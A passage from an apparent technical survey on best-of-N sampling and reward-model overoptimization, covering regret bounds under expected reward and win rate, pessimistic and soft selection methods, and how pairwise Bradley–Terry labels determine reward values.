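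5. If none is accepted, return one more draw from π_ref.

In the example with the overrated response, setting β = 0.005 gives a threshold λ of about 0.966. The good response then has a multiplier of 4.0, the overrated one 6.8, and all the others zero. The algorithm accepts the overrated response every time it comes up and the good one only 59% of the time, but the good one comes up 5,000 times as often. The target policy therefore returns the overrated response about 0.03% of the time. Increasing N only brings the algorithm closer to this target, whereas best-of-N returns the overrated response more often as N grows, reaching 39% at N = 10,000.

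For N of at least order (R_max/β)·log(R_max/(β·ε_RM)), regret is at most of order

√(C·ε_RM²) + β·C + ε_RM²/β.

A large β makes the policy too conservative, which increases the β·C term, and a small β makes it rely too heavily on r̂. Setting β = ε_RM/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C·ε_RM²), so the algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. With C = 4 and ε_RM = 0.01, this gives β = 0.005 and a bound of 0.06, compared with 0.23 for best-of-N. However, it needs about 2,000 draws, while best-of-N needs 240. Some increase is unavoidable because any algorithm has regret of about 1/N on the problem with rare good responses, so reducing regret to ε_RM takes at least on the order of 1/ε_RM draws.

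Choosing β well still depends on C and ε_RM, which nobody knows. In the example, though, a β four times too large or too small less than doubles the bound, from 0.06 to about 0.105. Once β is fixed, extra draws can't push performance below the guaranteed level, a property the paper calls scaling-monotonicity. Performance can still fall if it starts above that level.

Unlike best-of-N, the algorithm needs the gaps between scores, not just their order. Pairwise labels can't determine the scores' absolute level, but the algorithm doesn't need it, because adding a constant to every score moves λ by the same amount and leaves the target policy unchanged.

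### Why a KL penalty can need exponentially many draws

The KL-regularized optimum under r̂ is a more familiar target. Rejection sampling can approximate it too, but that policy's multipliers can be as large as exp(R_max/β), and the number of draws has to grow with them. With the χ² penalty, the largest multiplier is only of order R_max/β.

Suppose that β = 0.1, one response scores 1 and all others score 0, and π_ref produces the high-scoring response with probability exp(−10), or about once in 22,000 draws. The KL-regularized policy returns that response half the time, but an algorithm that can only return what it has drawn would need about 22,000 draws to draw it once. With β = 0.05 and a response of probability exp(−20), it would need about 485 million. In the first example, the χ² penalty with β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of the high-scoring response by at most 11, so its policy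 returns that response about once in 2,000 times.

The KL-regularized policy is also more sensitive to reward model errors. If the true reward of that response were 0, ε_RM would be only 0.007, yet the policy would still return it half the time. A larger β would help here, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that on some problems no β brings the KL-regularized policy down to the floor.

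### Soft best-of-N

Choosing randomly among the N candidates, with higher scores more likely to be chosen, also limits reliance on r̂. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses soft best-of-N, which returns candidate y_i with probability proportional to exp(r̂(x,y_i)/β). This method approaches ordinary best-of-N as β approaches zero, and a plain draw from π_ref as β grows. For a fixed β, its output distribution approaches the KL-regularized optimum under r̂ as N increases, but a small β requires a large N to get close.

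Smoothing limits overoptimization. With scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by at most N/(1 + (N−1)·exp(−1/β)), which is below exp(1/β) for every N. At β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.4, so by the change of measure, r̂ exceeds the true reward of the output by at most 0.027 on average when ε_RM = 0.01. But the same limit applies to rare responses that are good, and raising it by lowering β exposes the learner to the problems of the KL-regularized policy.

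Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-N relative to the best possible response. They first replace each score with its quantile among draws from π_ref, so an increasing transformation of r̂ doesn't change their measure of error. With β as above (they write β for its inverse), the bound is

√ε_β·(√C_r̂ + √C_r*) + √(2·log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)) + β·log C_r*.

C_r* is one divided by the probability that π_ref produces a response with the highest true reward, and C_r̂ is the same quantity for responses with the highest r̂. The error ε_β is an average of squared errors that gives extra weight to large ones. It approaches the ordinary mean as β grows and the largest squared error as β approaches zero.

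For ordinary best-of-N, the β·log C_r* term disappears and ε_β becomes the largest squared error on any response. The bound then doesn't grow with N, unlike √(N·ε_RM²), but it can be useless when the response r̂ scores highest is rare. If that response has probability 1/20,000, the bound exceeds 1 unless the largest squared error is below 1/20,000.

When the reward model is perfect, best-of-N has a lower regret bound than soft best-of-N. With an imperfect model, the soft bound can be lower for some β, provided that log C_r* is small enough relative to the gain from using ε_β instead of the largest error. These are upper bounds, so a lower one doesn't prove that soft best-of-N has less regret. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies more generally whether to trust high scores or discount them, and gives a regret bound for any method that reweights draws from π_ref.

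Aminian and colleagues generated up to 256 responses per prompt with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and used a language-model judge as the true reward for harmlessness. When they selected responses with a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small, with normalized scores staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With ArmoRM, the stronger reward model, scores reached about 0.85.

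### Experiments with pessimism

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They used several small language models as π_ref and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses, then repeatedly drew subsets to simulate different values of N. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

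The table compares the two methods at N = 2^13 = 8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as π_ref. Each figure is the percentage change relative to the model's own accuracy, not the change in percentage points.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.61 | +0.87 | +3.32 | +3.41 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.10 | +5.61 | +15.36 | +18.36 |
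| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.12 | +12.03 | +41.74 | +41.47 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +13.12 | +12.44 | +21.72 | +26.72 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 draws per question did worse on GSM8K than a single draw. Pessimism avoided this loss, but its 0.87% gain was smaller than its standard error. With the stronger reward models, the methods performed similarly, and most of the differences in the table are within the noise.

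Pessimism can also reduce accuracy. With Mistral-7B and ArmoRM on GSM8K, best-of-N raised accuracy by 64%, while pessimism raised it by only 53%. Part of the reason may be that a reward model's highest scores are sometimes reliable. On one GSM8K question, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers. Best-of-N with a large N would always answer that question correctly, and discounting high scores could only lower accuracy.

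The comparison also favours the pessimistic χ² method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly outperformed the χ² method in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of draws needed. They also question the use of expected true reward to measure performance, and prove that best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal when win rate is used instead.

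Huang and colleagues attribute the similar results to correctness being binary. Suppose π_ref answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and the comparator is a policy that draws from π_ref until it gets a correct answer. The comparator is four times as likely as π_ref to return any given correct answer, so C and C_∞ are both 4. The better guarantee for uniform coverage then applies, and best-of-N should already be close to optimal.

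They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage where rewards are graded, such as when a grader judges the quality of a whole proof. Their one test without an answer key used 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and was too noisy to separate the methods. The evidence that pessimism helps with graded rewards is therefore mostly theoretical. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a suitable form of pessimism strictly improves on best-of-N when the true reward is a linear function of normally distributed features. In that model, even a perfect scorer gains little from very large samples, because the best of N responses is on average at most √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean, a limit that rises only from 3.3 to 4.3 between N = 240 and N = 10,000.

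## Best-of-N judged by win rate

The case against best-of-N depends on measuring regret in expected true reward and measuring the quality of r̂ by its squared error. In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block replace both measures with pairwise ones and find that well-tuned best-of-N is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They were responding to the analysis by Huang and colleagues, which Block also co-wrote.

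If all feedback comes as pairwise labels, Sriraman and Block doubt that r* means anything beyond the order it gives to responses. Evaluations of open-ended tasks such as dialogue usually report a win rate. Squared error also depends on the scale of r̂, which doesn't affect the response that best-of-N selects.

### Counting misordered pairs

For a scoring function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if y scores higher than y′, ½ if they tie and 0 if y scores lower. The win rate of a policy π under r is the mean of φ_r(y, y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π_ref. The pairwise error compares r̂ with r* on two independent draws from π_ref:

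ε_pw = E|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|.

A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair tied under only one of the two functions counts as ½. Suppose r̂'s only error is ranking program b above program c. Two draws from π_ref are b and c, in either order, with probability 2·0.25·0.05, so ε_pw = 0.025.

Neither error measure bounds the other. If r̂ is ten times r*, ε_pw is zero but the squared error can be large. Conversely, suppose half of all responses have reward 1 and the rest have rewards spread between 0 and 0.005. If every score is off by 0.01, up or down at random, ε_RM is only 0.01, but r̂ misorders at least one pair in 16.

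### What M draws can't reproduce

Sriraman and Block also replace average coverage with a finer measure of how far the comparator is from π_ref:

E_M = E_{y∼π_ref}[(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − M)₊],

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. E_M adds up the probability that π* gives to responses in excess of M times their probability under π_ref.

A method that picks one of M draws from π_ref returns y with probability at most M·π_ref(y|x), so it cannot match π* where π*(y|x) is higher than that. E_M is therefore the smallest possible total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between π* and a policy that gives each response at most M times its probability under π_ref. Rejection sampling gets close to this minimum with somewhat more than M draws.

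For the comparator that always returns program c, which has probability 0.05, the ratio is 20, so E_M is 1 − M/20 for M up to 20 and zero for larger M. In general, E_M is at most C/(4M), so good average coverage makes E_M small once M is large.

### The bound for best-of-N

For every N, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_{N/log(1/ε_pw)}.

Increasing N raises the loss from selecting overrated responses but lowers the loss from missing good ones. The proof uses a truncated comparator π*_M, the policy closest to π* among those whose ratio to π_ref never exceeds M.

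1. Replacing π* with π*_M lowers the win rate by at most E_M. Judging π*_M by r̂ instead of r* changes its win rate by at most M·ε_pw, because π*_M is at most M times as likely as π_ref to return a response on which the two functions disagree.
2. As in the expected-reward proof, best-of-N does at least as well under r̂ as rejection sampling from the same N draws, which imitates π*_M with a loss of at most ½·exp(−N/M).
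3. Best-of-N has a ratio of at most N, so r̂ overstates its true win rate by at most N·ε_pw.

Adding these up gives an explicit bound for any M:

(M + N)·ε_pw + E_M + ½·exp(−N/M).

Setting M = N/log(1/ε_pw) makes the exponential equal to ε_pw and yields the theorem.

The error term from overrating is N·ε_pw here, rather than the √(N·ε_RM²) of the expected-reward analysis. Balancing it against C/N gives the rates below, which omit constants and logarithms and assume R_max = 1.

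| | Expected reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error of r̂ | ε_RM² | ε_pw |
| Cost of overrating at N draws | √(N·ε_RM²) | N·ε_pw |
| Floor for any algorithm | √(C·ε_RM²) | √(C·ε_pw) |
| Best-of-N with the best N | (C·ε_RM²)^(1/3) | √(C·ε_pw) |

### Why the earlier counterexample fails

Huang and colleagues' lower bound for best-of-N relies on rare responses with large errors in value. An error affects a win rate only through the comparisons it reverses, however large it is.

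Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, except for one response that has probability 1/10,000 and reward 1. The reward model scores it at 0.05, so ε_RM is about 0.01. The comparator returns this response 5% of the time and otherwise draws from the best 1%. An algorithm that always draws from the best 1% but never returns the rare response loses about 0.045 in expected reward, nearly a third of the comparator's total. Its win rate is only 0.00025 lower, because its responses beat 99.5% of draws from π_ref on average.

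This explanation doesn't apply when true rewards are 0 or 1, because win-rate regret is then exactly half of expected-reward regret. Best-of-N still does well, but for a different reason. If r̂ also takes only the values 0 and 1, the responses it gets wrong have total probability ε_RM², and N draws include one of them with probability at most N·ε_RM². When N·ε_RM² is below 1, it is smaller than √(N·ε_RM²). Regret can reach the larger value only with graded rewards, which let many small errors add up.

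Overoptimization still occurs under the new objective. In the earlier example with one overrated response, ε_pw is only about 0.00006, yet best-of-N's win rate falls from 0.87 at N = 16 to 0.68 at N = 10,000 and 0.38 at N = 100,000, which is worse than a single draw.

### Lower bounds for every algorithm

Sriraman and Block prove that no algorithm with sample-and-evaluate access can do much better. For any algorithm and any ε below ½, there is a problem with ε_pw ≤ ε on which the algorithm's regret is at least a constant times the minimum of M·ε + E_M over M. The proof assumes that, for every probability between 0 and 1, some set of responses has that probability under π_ref.

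In the hard problem, r̂ gives every response the same score. For any algorithm, there is a set A with probability ε under π_ref from which the algorithm returns a response with probability at most 2ε. The true reward is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and the comparator's probability of returning a response from A is larger than π_ref's by a large factor. With ε = 0.001 and a factor of 100, the comparator returns a response from A 10% of the time and the algorithm does so at most 0.2% of the time. Win-rate regret is half the difference, or at least 0.049. The smallest value of M·ε + E_M is 0.1, so the bound is within about a factor of two here.

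They also show that some problems need many draws even with a perfect reward model. Let the reward be 1 on the best 1% of responses and 0 on the rest, and let the comparator draw only from that 1%. An algorithm's N draws all miss the best 1% with probability 0.99^N, and its regret is then ½, so its overall regret is at least ½·0.99^N. Getting this bound below 0.01 takes about 390 draws. If the best responses have probability 1/M instead, reaching regret δ takes on the order of M·log(1/δ) draws.

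### A worked case

Suppose π* is uniform on the best 1% of π_ref's responses, rewards have no ties, and ε_pw = 0.001. The ratio π*/π_ref is 100 on those responses and zero elsewhere, so E_M = 0.01·(100 − M) = 1 − M/100 for M up to 100, and E_M = 0 for larger M. The comparator π* has a win rate of 0.995.

With M = 100, the explicit bound becomes 0.1 + 0.001·N + ½·exp(−N/100). It reaches its minimum of about 0.36 near N = 160, where it guarantees a win rate of only about 0.63. A perfect scorer would give best-of-160 a win rate of 0.994.

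The theorem's compact formula is useless in this case. Regret can't exceed 1, but the formula's E_M term doesn't vanish until N is about 690, when its other term has reached 4.8. Most of that excess comes from multiplying N·ε_pw by log(1/ε_pw), a factor the proof doesn't need. At M = N/log(1/ε_pw), the sum (M + N)·ε_pw is below 2N·ε_pw, and the explicit bound at N = 690 is 0.79.

An ε_pw of 0.001 is also far better than real reward models achieve. The learned models in Razin and colleagues' experiments ordered 59% to 66% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to an ε_pw of at least 0.34. N·ε_pw then exceeds 1 by N = 3, so the theorem guarantees nothing for ordinary uses of best-of-N. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated among the responses that r̂ ranks highest. ε_pw counts these errors the same as errors between typical responses, which do much less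 harm.

### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block's remedy for overoptimization keeps a fixed fraction of the candidates:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them with r̂.
2. Keep the top ⌈N/M⌉, breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of those at random.

With M = 100, this is ordinary best-of-N up to N = 100. At N = 1,000 it picks from the top 10, and at N = 10,000 from the top 100. As N grows, the output approaches a random draw from the best 1/M of π_ref's responses by r̂. This target maximizes expected r̂ minus R_max·E_M(π‖π_ref), where E_M(π‖π_ref) is the same measure with π in place of π*. It is also the best policy by r̂ among those with ratios of at most M. Unlike the target of InferenceTimePessimism, it depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

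The regret is at most a constant times

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

N no longer multiplies ε_pw, so extra draws can't weaken the guarantee. In the worked case, the proof gives about 2M·ε_pw + 1/N at M = 100:

| N | Bound for best-of-N | Bound for the top-fraction sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 160 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The two procedures are identical at N = 100, so the difference in that row comes entirely from the proofs. In the example with one overrated response, best-of-10,000 has a win rate of 0.68, while the sampler with M = 4 picks from the top 2,500 and has a win rate of about 0.87.

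The paper states the theorem for any reward model, but the 1/N term fails when scores tie. Take M = N = 100 and a perfectly accurate r̂ that is 1 on the best 1% of responses and 0 elsewhere. Both E_M and ε_pw are zero, and the sampler is best-of-100. It misses the best 1% with probability 0.37, so its regret is 0.18. With M = N, regret stays near 0.18 as N grows, while 1/N goes to zero. The proof breaks ties with random numbers, then treats the selected response's number as an ordinary random draw, although selection favours high numbers. A bound with √(M/N) in place of 1/N, which follows from the paper's theorem for other baselines, still holds when scores tie. Learned reward models seldom give different texts the same score, but ties do occur when π_ref repeats a short answer.

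Practitioners still have to choose M, and the best value depends on ε_pw and the comparator, which are both unknown. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method when protection against a large N isn't needed.

### Comparing against another model

Evaluations often measure win rate against a fixed strong model instead of π_ref. AlpacaEval, for example, has used GPT-4 as the baseline. Sriraman and Block extend their results to a baseline q whose ratio q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most L for every response. The overrating cost of best-of-N is then multiplied by L. For the top-fraction sampler, the bound becomes

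L·E_M + L·M·ε_pw + √(M/N).

The last term is slower because the baseline's responses may cluster near the sampler's cutoff, where a small shift in the cutoff can change the outcomes of many comparisons.

If the baseline is best-of-16 from π_ref, L is at most 16. In the worked case, multiplying the overrating term by 16 is enough to make the best-of-N bound useless. For a separate model such as GPT-4, L could be extremely large, because the ratio is between the probabilities of entire texts. Sriraman and Block say uniformly bounded ratios are unlikely for reasonable comparators because modern models' responses are so long, and this objection also applies to their own baseline q.

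### When the χ² penalty does badly

On the new objective, the χ²-regularized policy behind InferenceTimePessimism can be worse than the top-fraction policy by any chosen factor, even with the best β. The construction uses three kinds of response. With one choice of numbers it looks like this:

| Response | Probability under π_ref | r* | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 0.1 |
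| Overrated | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model r̂ overrates one response and is wrong only about pairs that contain it, so ε_pw is about 0.002. A policy that draws at random from the top 10% by r̂ returns the overrated response 1% of the time, and its win-rate regret is 0.0095. The χ² policy returns it more often because it weights responses by how far their scores exceed a threshold, and r̂ scores the overrated response ten times as high as the good one. At its best β, the χ² policy returns the overrated response 9% of the time, and its win-rate regret is 0.087.

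The problem comes from treating the gap between scores of 0.1 and 1 as meaningful. Replacing each score with its quantile under π_ref before applying the χ² penalty gives the good and overrated responses almost the same score, and a suitable β then reduces the regret to about 0.010.

This result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes a reward model that estimates values well. The reward model in the example only orders responses well. Its ε_RM is about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their theorem gives no useful guarantee here.

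### Which objective to use

The two analyses use different objectives, and either objective can mislead when applied to the other's problem. Suppose reward is the fraction of ten tests a program passes, and nearly all the programs that π_ref writes for a prompt fail all ten. One program passes three tests and beats 99% of draws, and another passes all ten and beats 99.9%. Always returning the first program instead of the second lowers the win rate by only 0.009 but the expected reward by 0.7. A developer with a test suite can measure that loss in reward and has good reason to care about it.

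Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards are unbounded, any algorithm can have arbitrarily large regret in expected reward even when ε_pw and E_M are both close to zero. Their optimality result for best-of-N therefore doesn't guarantee low regret in expected reward when a few responses have far higher rewards than the rest, or when a rare failure is very harmful.

Suppose we have two pieces of advice instead of programs, and the only evidence is that every annotator prefers the second. Rewards of 0.3 and 1 fit that evidence, but so do rewards of 0.3 and 0.31. Returning the first piece loses 0.7 in one case and 0.01 in the other, and we can't tell which is right however many unanimous labels we collect. An expected-reward guarantee would then be about a quantity that we can't check from the labels.

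The Bradley–Terry model gets around this by using the annotators' disagreements. Under the model, a reward gap of 0.7 means that 67% of labels favour the better response, and a gap of 0.01 means that barely more than half do. Reward differences can then be tested against labels, provided that annotators really do err in this way. Sriraman and Block count the response with the higher r* as a certain winner, but under the same assumption, an evaluation that counts single votes would credit it with an average of 0.67 of a win for the larger gap and about 0.50 for the smaller. The win rates that developers report therefore depend partly on the size of the reward gaps.

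## Turning pairwise labels into reward values

The guarantees for best-of-N assume a given reward model r̂ and bound regret in terms of its error. Restating them in terms of labels requires knowing how much can be learned about r* from n pairwise labels. That depends on whether the learner needs the order of the responses or the differences between their rewards.

### What the labels determine

The Bradley–Terry formula can be inverted. If annotators prefer y to y′ with probability p, then

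r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′) = log(p/(1−p)).

Program c from the earlier example beats program a in 69% of labels. The log-odds of that win rate, log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, equal the gap between their true rewards of 1.0 and 0.2. Rewards of 8.0 and 7.2 would produce the same win rate, so labels determine r* only up to an additive constant c(x) for each prompt.

Best-of-N doesn't need the constant c(x), since it uses only the order of the scores. Regret doesn't depend on it either. A policy's probabilities sum to 1, so c(x) is added to the expected reward of both the comparator and the algorithm, and cancels when we subtract them.

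The constant does affect ε_RM. A reward model equal to r* + 0.5 has ε_RM = 0.5 even though it always selects the right response. What matters is the error left after subtracting the best constant. If D = r̂ − r*, the square of that remaining error is the variance of D over draws from π_ref, and for two independent draws

E[(D(x,y) − D(x,y′))²] = 2·Var(D).

The left side is the mean squared error in reward differences, which labels can reduce. Adding the same constant to every score does not change how best-of-N or InferenceTimePessimism behaves, so we can take ε_RM² in their guarantees to be half of this error.

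Pairwise labels also don't determine the unit of reward. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, write the preference probability as σ((r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′))/s), where s measures how noisy the annotator is. Doubling both the rewards and s leaves this probability unchanged. The usual convention sets s = 1, so rewards are measured in units of annotator noise. A gap of 1 then means that 73% of labels favour the better response. Under this convention, a developer can't simply declare that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, if annotators prefer the best response to the worst 999 times in 1,000, R_max must be at least 6.9.

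Finally, the compared pairs have to connect the responses. If annotators compare a only with b, and c only with d, the labels give no information about the gap between a and c unless the reward model assumes some relation between them, such as a reward that is linear in known features. Li and Xu give a necessary and sufficient condition for such linear models. Roughly, every parameter change the model allows must alter the reward difference on at least one compared pair.

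### When exact probabilities aren't enough

To invert the formula, the learner must know the curve σ, and the curve must have a positive slope everywhere in the range of possible gaps. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even for a learner who knows every preference probability exactly. In both proofs, the learner must choose between a sure outcome and a gamble.

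Suppose that the learner doesn't know the curve. Annotators prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The usual sigmoid fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond it fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The learner can have the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst with probability 0.39. With the first set of rewards the gamble is worth −0.02, so the sure outcome is better. With the second it is worth 0.005, so the gamble is better. (The published proof has the two probabilities the other way round, which makes the sure outcome better in both cases. Exchanging them repairs the example.)

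The other lemma assumes the curve is known but allows it to have flat stretches. If annotators never make a mistake, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero, and every comparison is unanimous. Three outcomes could then have rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1, or of 1, 0 and −0.5, and the comparisons would be the same. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, while the middle outcome is worth 0 in both. Complete knowledge of the preferences therefore doesn't settle whether the gamble is better than the middle outcome.

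Neither lemma is a problem for best-of-N on a single prompt, because choosing among individual responses requires only their order. The lemmas matter when a developer compares whole policies, such as a model that always gives a decent answer and one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor.

### Simulating a reward oracle

When both conditions hold, a learner can turn comparisons back into numbers and feed them to any algorithm that expects rewards. Wang and colleagues' Preference-to-Reward Interface does this while limiting how often it asks annotators. It starts with a class of candidate reward functions that is assumed to contain r*, and it draws one baseline response y₀ at random. When the reinforcement learning algorithm requests a reward for a response y, the interface proceeds as follows:

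1. If the algorithm has requested the reward of y before, return the same number again.
2. Otherwise, check how far the remaining candidate functions disagree about r(y) − r(y₀). If the spread is below a tolerance 2ε₀, return the value from any one of them, without asking for a label.
3. If the spread is larger, obtain m labels comparing y with y₀, and return the gap at which σ matches the observed share of wins.
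4. Discard every candidate function whose squared deviations from the gaps measured so far add up to more than ε₀²/4.

The returned number estimates r*(y) − r*(y₀), not r*(y), but the two differ by a constant, which does no harm.

The interface can save labels by returning a reward for a program that has none. Suppose every candidate function is a multiple of the number of tests passed, and take program a as the baseline. Program c passes eight more tests than a, and program b passes three more. If the gap between a and c is estimated from labels to be 0.80, each test is worth 0.1, and every remaining function must give b a reward close to 0.3.

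How often a new response still needs labels depends on the class of reward functions. Wang and colleagues measure this by the eluder dimension d, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of responses in which no response's reward can be predicted from the rewards of the previous ones. For a linear reward, d is about the number of parameters. The interface sends at most d different responses to annotators and needs m labels for each, where m is of order d·log(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²) and α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible gaps. The factor of d appears in m because the errors of up to d measurements add up in step 4, and the true reward function must still pass that test.

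The interface uses about d²/(α²g²) labels in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here g is the largest reward error that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate, and ε₀ is set to g/2.

### What the simulation costs

The algorithm draws the same number of responses as it would with a reward oracle, and the number of labels doesn't grow with the number of draws. Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler schemes. Asking annotators about every response would make the number of labels grow with the length of training, and would pause training at each step until they answered. Learning the whole reward function in advance would require data that already cover the good responses, and collecting such data is at least as hard as the original problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be more difficult than ordinary reinforcement learning.

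That conclusion is about the number of draws, but the number of labels can still be far larger than the number of reward readings. With one prompt, K possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1, their result for small finite problems gives about K/ε² draws and K²/(α²ε²) labels for a policy within ε of the best. A reward oracle would give one reading per draw, so the bound on labels is larger than the number of readings by a factor of K/α². This is about 26K, since α, the smallest slope of σ in this range, is σ′(1) ≈ 0.197. The factor of K may partly reflect a loose analysis, because the interface treats the underlying algorithm as a black box.

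The interface also assumes that m labels on the same pair are independent, which is hard to arrange with one annotator. If an annotator ranks K items at once, the interface could in theory submit K/2 copies each of y and y₀ and get K/2 independent comparisons from a single ranking. Wang and colleagues similarly think a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently.

The factor 1/α² is the more serious cost. For rewards between 0 and 10, α is about 0.000045 and 1/α² is nearly 500 million.

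### The price of a flat sigmoid

The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat for large gaps. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the better response's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 9 to 10 raises that chance only from 0.99988 to 0.99995. A learner has to detect this second change to tell a gap of 9 from a gap of 10.

The share of wins in m labels has variance p(1−p)/m, and for the sigmoid p(1−p) equals the slope σ′(Δ) at the true gap Δ. Dividing the error in the share by this slope gives the error in the gap, so the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(m·σ′(Δ)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 100/σ′(Δ) labels.

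| Gap Δ | Chance that one label is right | Labels to rank the pair with 99% reliability | Labels to measure Δ with standard error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no right answer | no order to find | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 23 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1 | 2.2 million |

When the reward gap Δ between two responses is large, nearly all the information about it comes from upsets, the labels that favour the worse response. Estimating the frequency of upsets to within 10% takes about 100 of them and gives the gap to within 0.1. At Δ = 10, an upset occurs about once in 22,000 labels.

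A reward oracle doesn't have this problem. If each reading has a standard deviation of 1, then 200 readings of each response, or 400 in total, estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.1, whether Δ is 0 or 10. Reaching the same precision with pairwise labels takes no more labels than readings at Δ = 0, but about 5,500 times as many at Δ = 10.

The third column shows the opposite trend. Large gaps need few labels to rank but many to measure. At Δ = 5, one label gives the right order with probability 0.993, while measuring the gap takes 15,000 labels.

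The calculation also shows that the interface's 1/α² factor overstates how many labels are needed. Its proof uses a concentration inequality that treats every label as being as noisy as a coin flip, but labels on a pair with a large reward gap hardly vary. Accounting for this leaves a single factor of 1/σ′(Δ), which is still about 22,000 at Δ = 10. For parametric Bradley–Terry models, Li and Xu show that this remaining factor isn't just a product of the analysis. Their lower bounds on the error of any estimator depend on the total Fisher information in the labels, which measures how precisely the data can determine a parameter, and one label on a pair with gap Δ contributes an amount proportional to σ′(Δ).

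### Choosing the other response

A learner who chooses which pairs to label can avoid much of this problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the error in a reward is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by that probability's slope at the reward gap between the two responses. Several online methods draw the second response from π_ref or another weak policy. As training improves the first response, the gap widens, the first response wins nearly every time, and the labels stop providing information about how to improve it.

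Suppose two good responses have rewards of 9 and 10 and the baseline has a reward of 0. Ranking the two responses with 99% reliability takes 23 labels when comparing them directly, but roughly 300,000 in total when comparing each with the baseline. The Preference-to-Reward Interface makes the second kind of comparison, using a baseline that it draws at random and never replaces.

Intermediate responses also make large reward gaps easier to measure. If the learner has responses with rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, it can measure the gap of 10 as the sum of five gaps of 2. To keep the standard error of the sum at 0.1, it needs about 4,800 labels for each gap, or about 24,000 in total instead of 2.2 million. The learner first has to find these responses, which is an exploration problem. Some algorithms in the section "Exploration with pairwise labels alone" use a related idea to avoid exponential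 dependence on R_max. Wang and colleagues likewise conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the smallest slope in their bound.

### Fitting a reward model to n labels

Developers usually fit r̂ to all the labels at once by maximum likelihood. Wang and colleagues find that this can take fewer labels than measuring responses one by one. In one of their examples, replacing the interface with a direct likelihood fit makes the label count scale linearly with the eluder dimension instead of cubically.

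Consider a learner that draws n independent pairs from π_ref, gets one label for each, and picks the most likely reward function from a finite class 𝓡 that contains r*. Let P* be the true probability that annotators prefer y to y′, and P̂ the probability that r̂ predicts. A standard bound says that, with probability at least 1−δ,

E[(P̂ − P*)²] ≤ constant · log(|𝓡|/δ)/n,

where the average runs over pairs from π_ref. The bound contains no factor that depends on R_max, because it concerns how well r̂ predicts labels and not how well it estimates rewards.

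Getting from probabilities to rewards means dividing by the slope again. Between gaps of −R_max and R_max the sigmoid's slope is at least exp(−R_max)/4, so an error in a reward difference is at most 4·exp(R_max) times the error in the corresponding probability. Therefore

ε_RM² ≤ constant · exp(2·R_max)·log(|𝓡|/δ)/n,

with ε_RM measured after subtracting the best constant. The error ε_RM shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it carries a factor of exp(R_max). A finer argument, which uses the low variance of lopsided labels as above, reduces this factor to exp(R_max/2).

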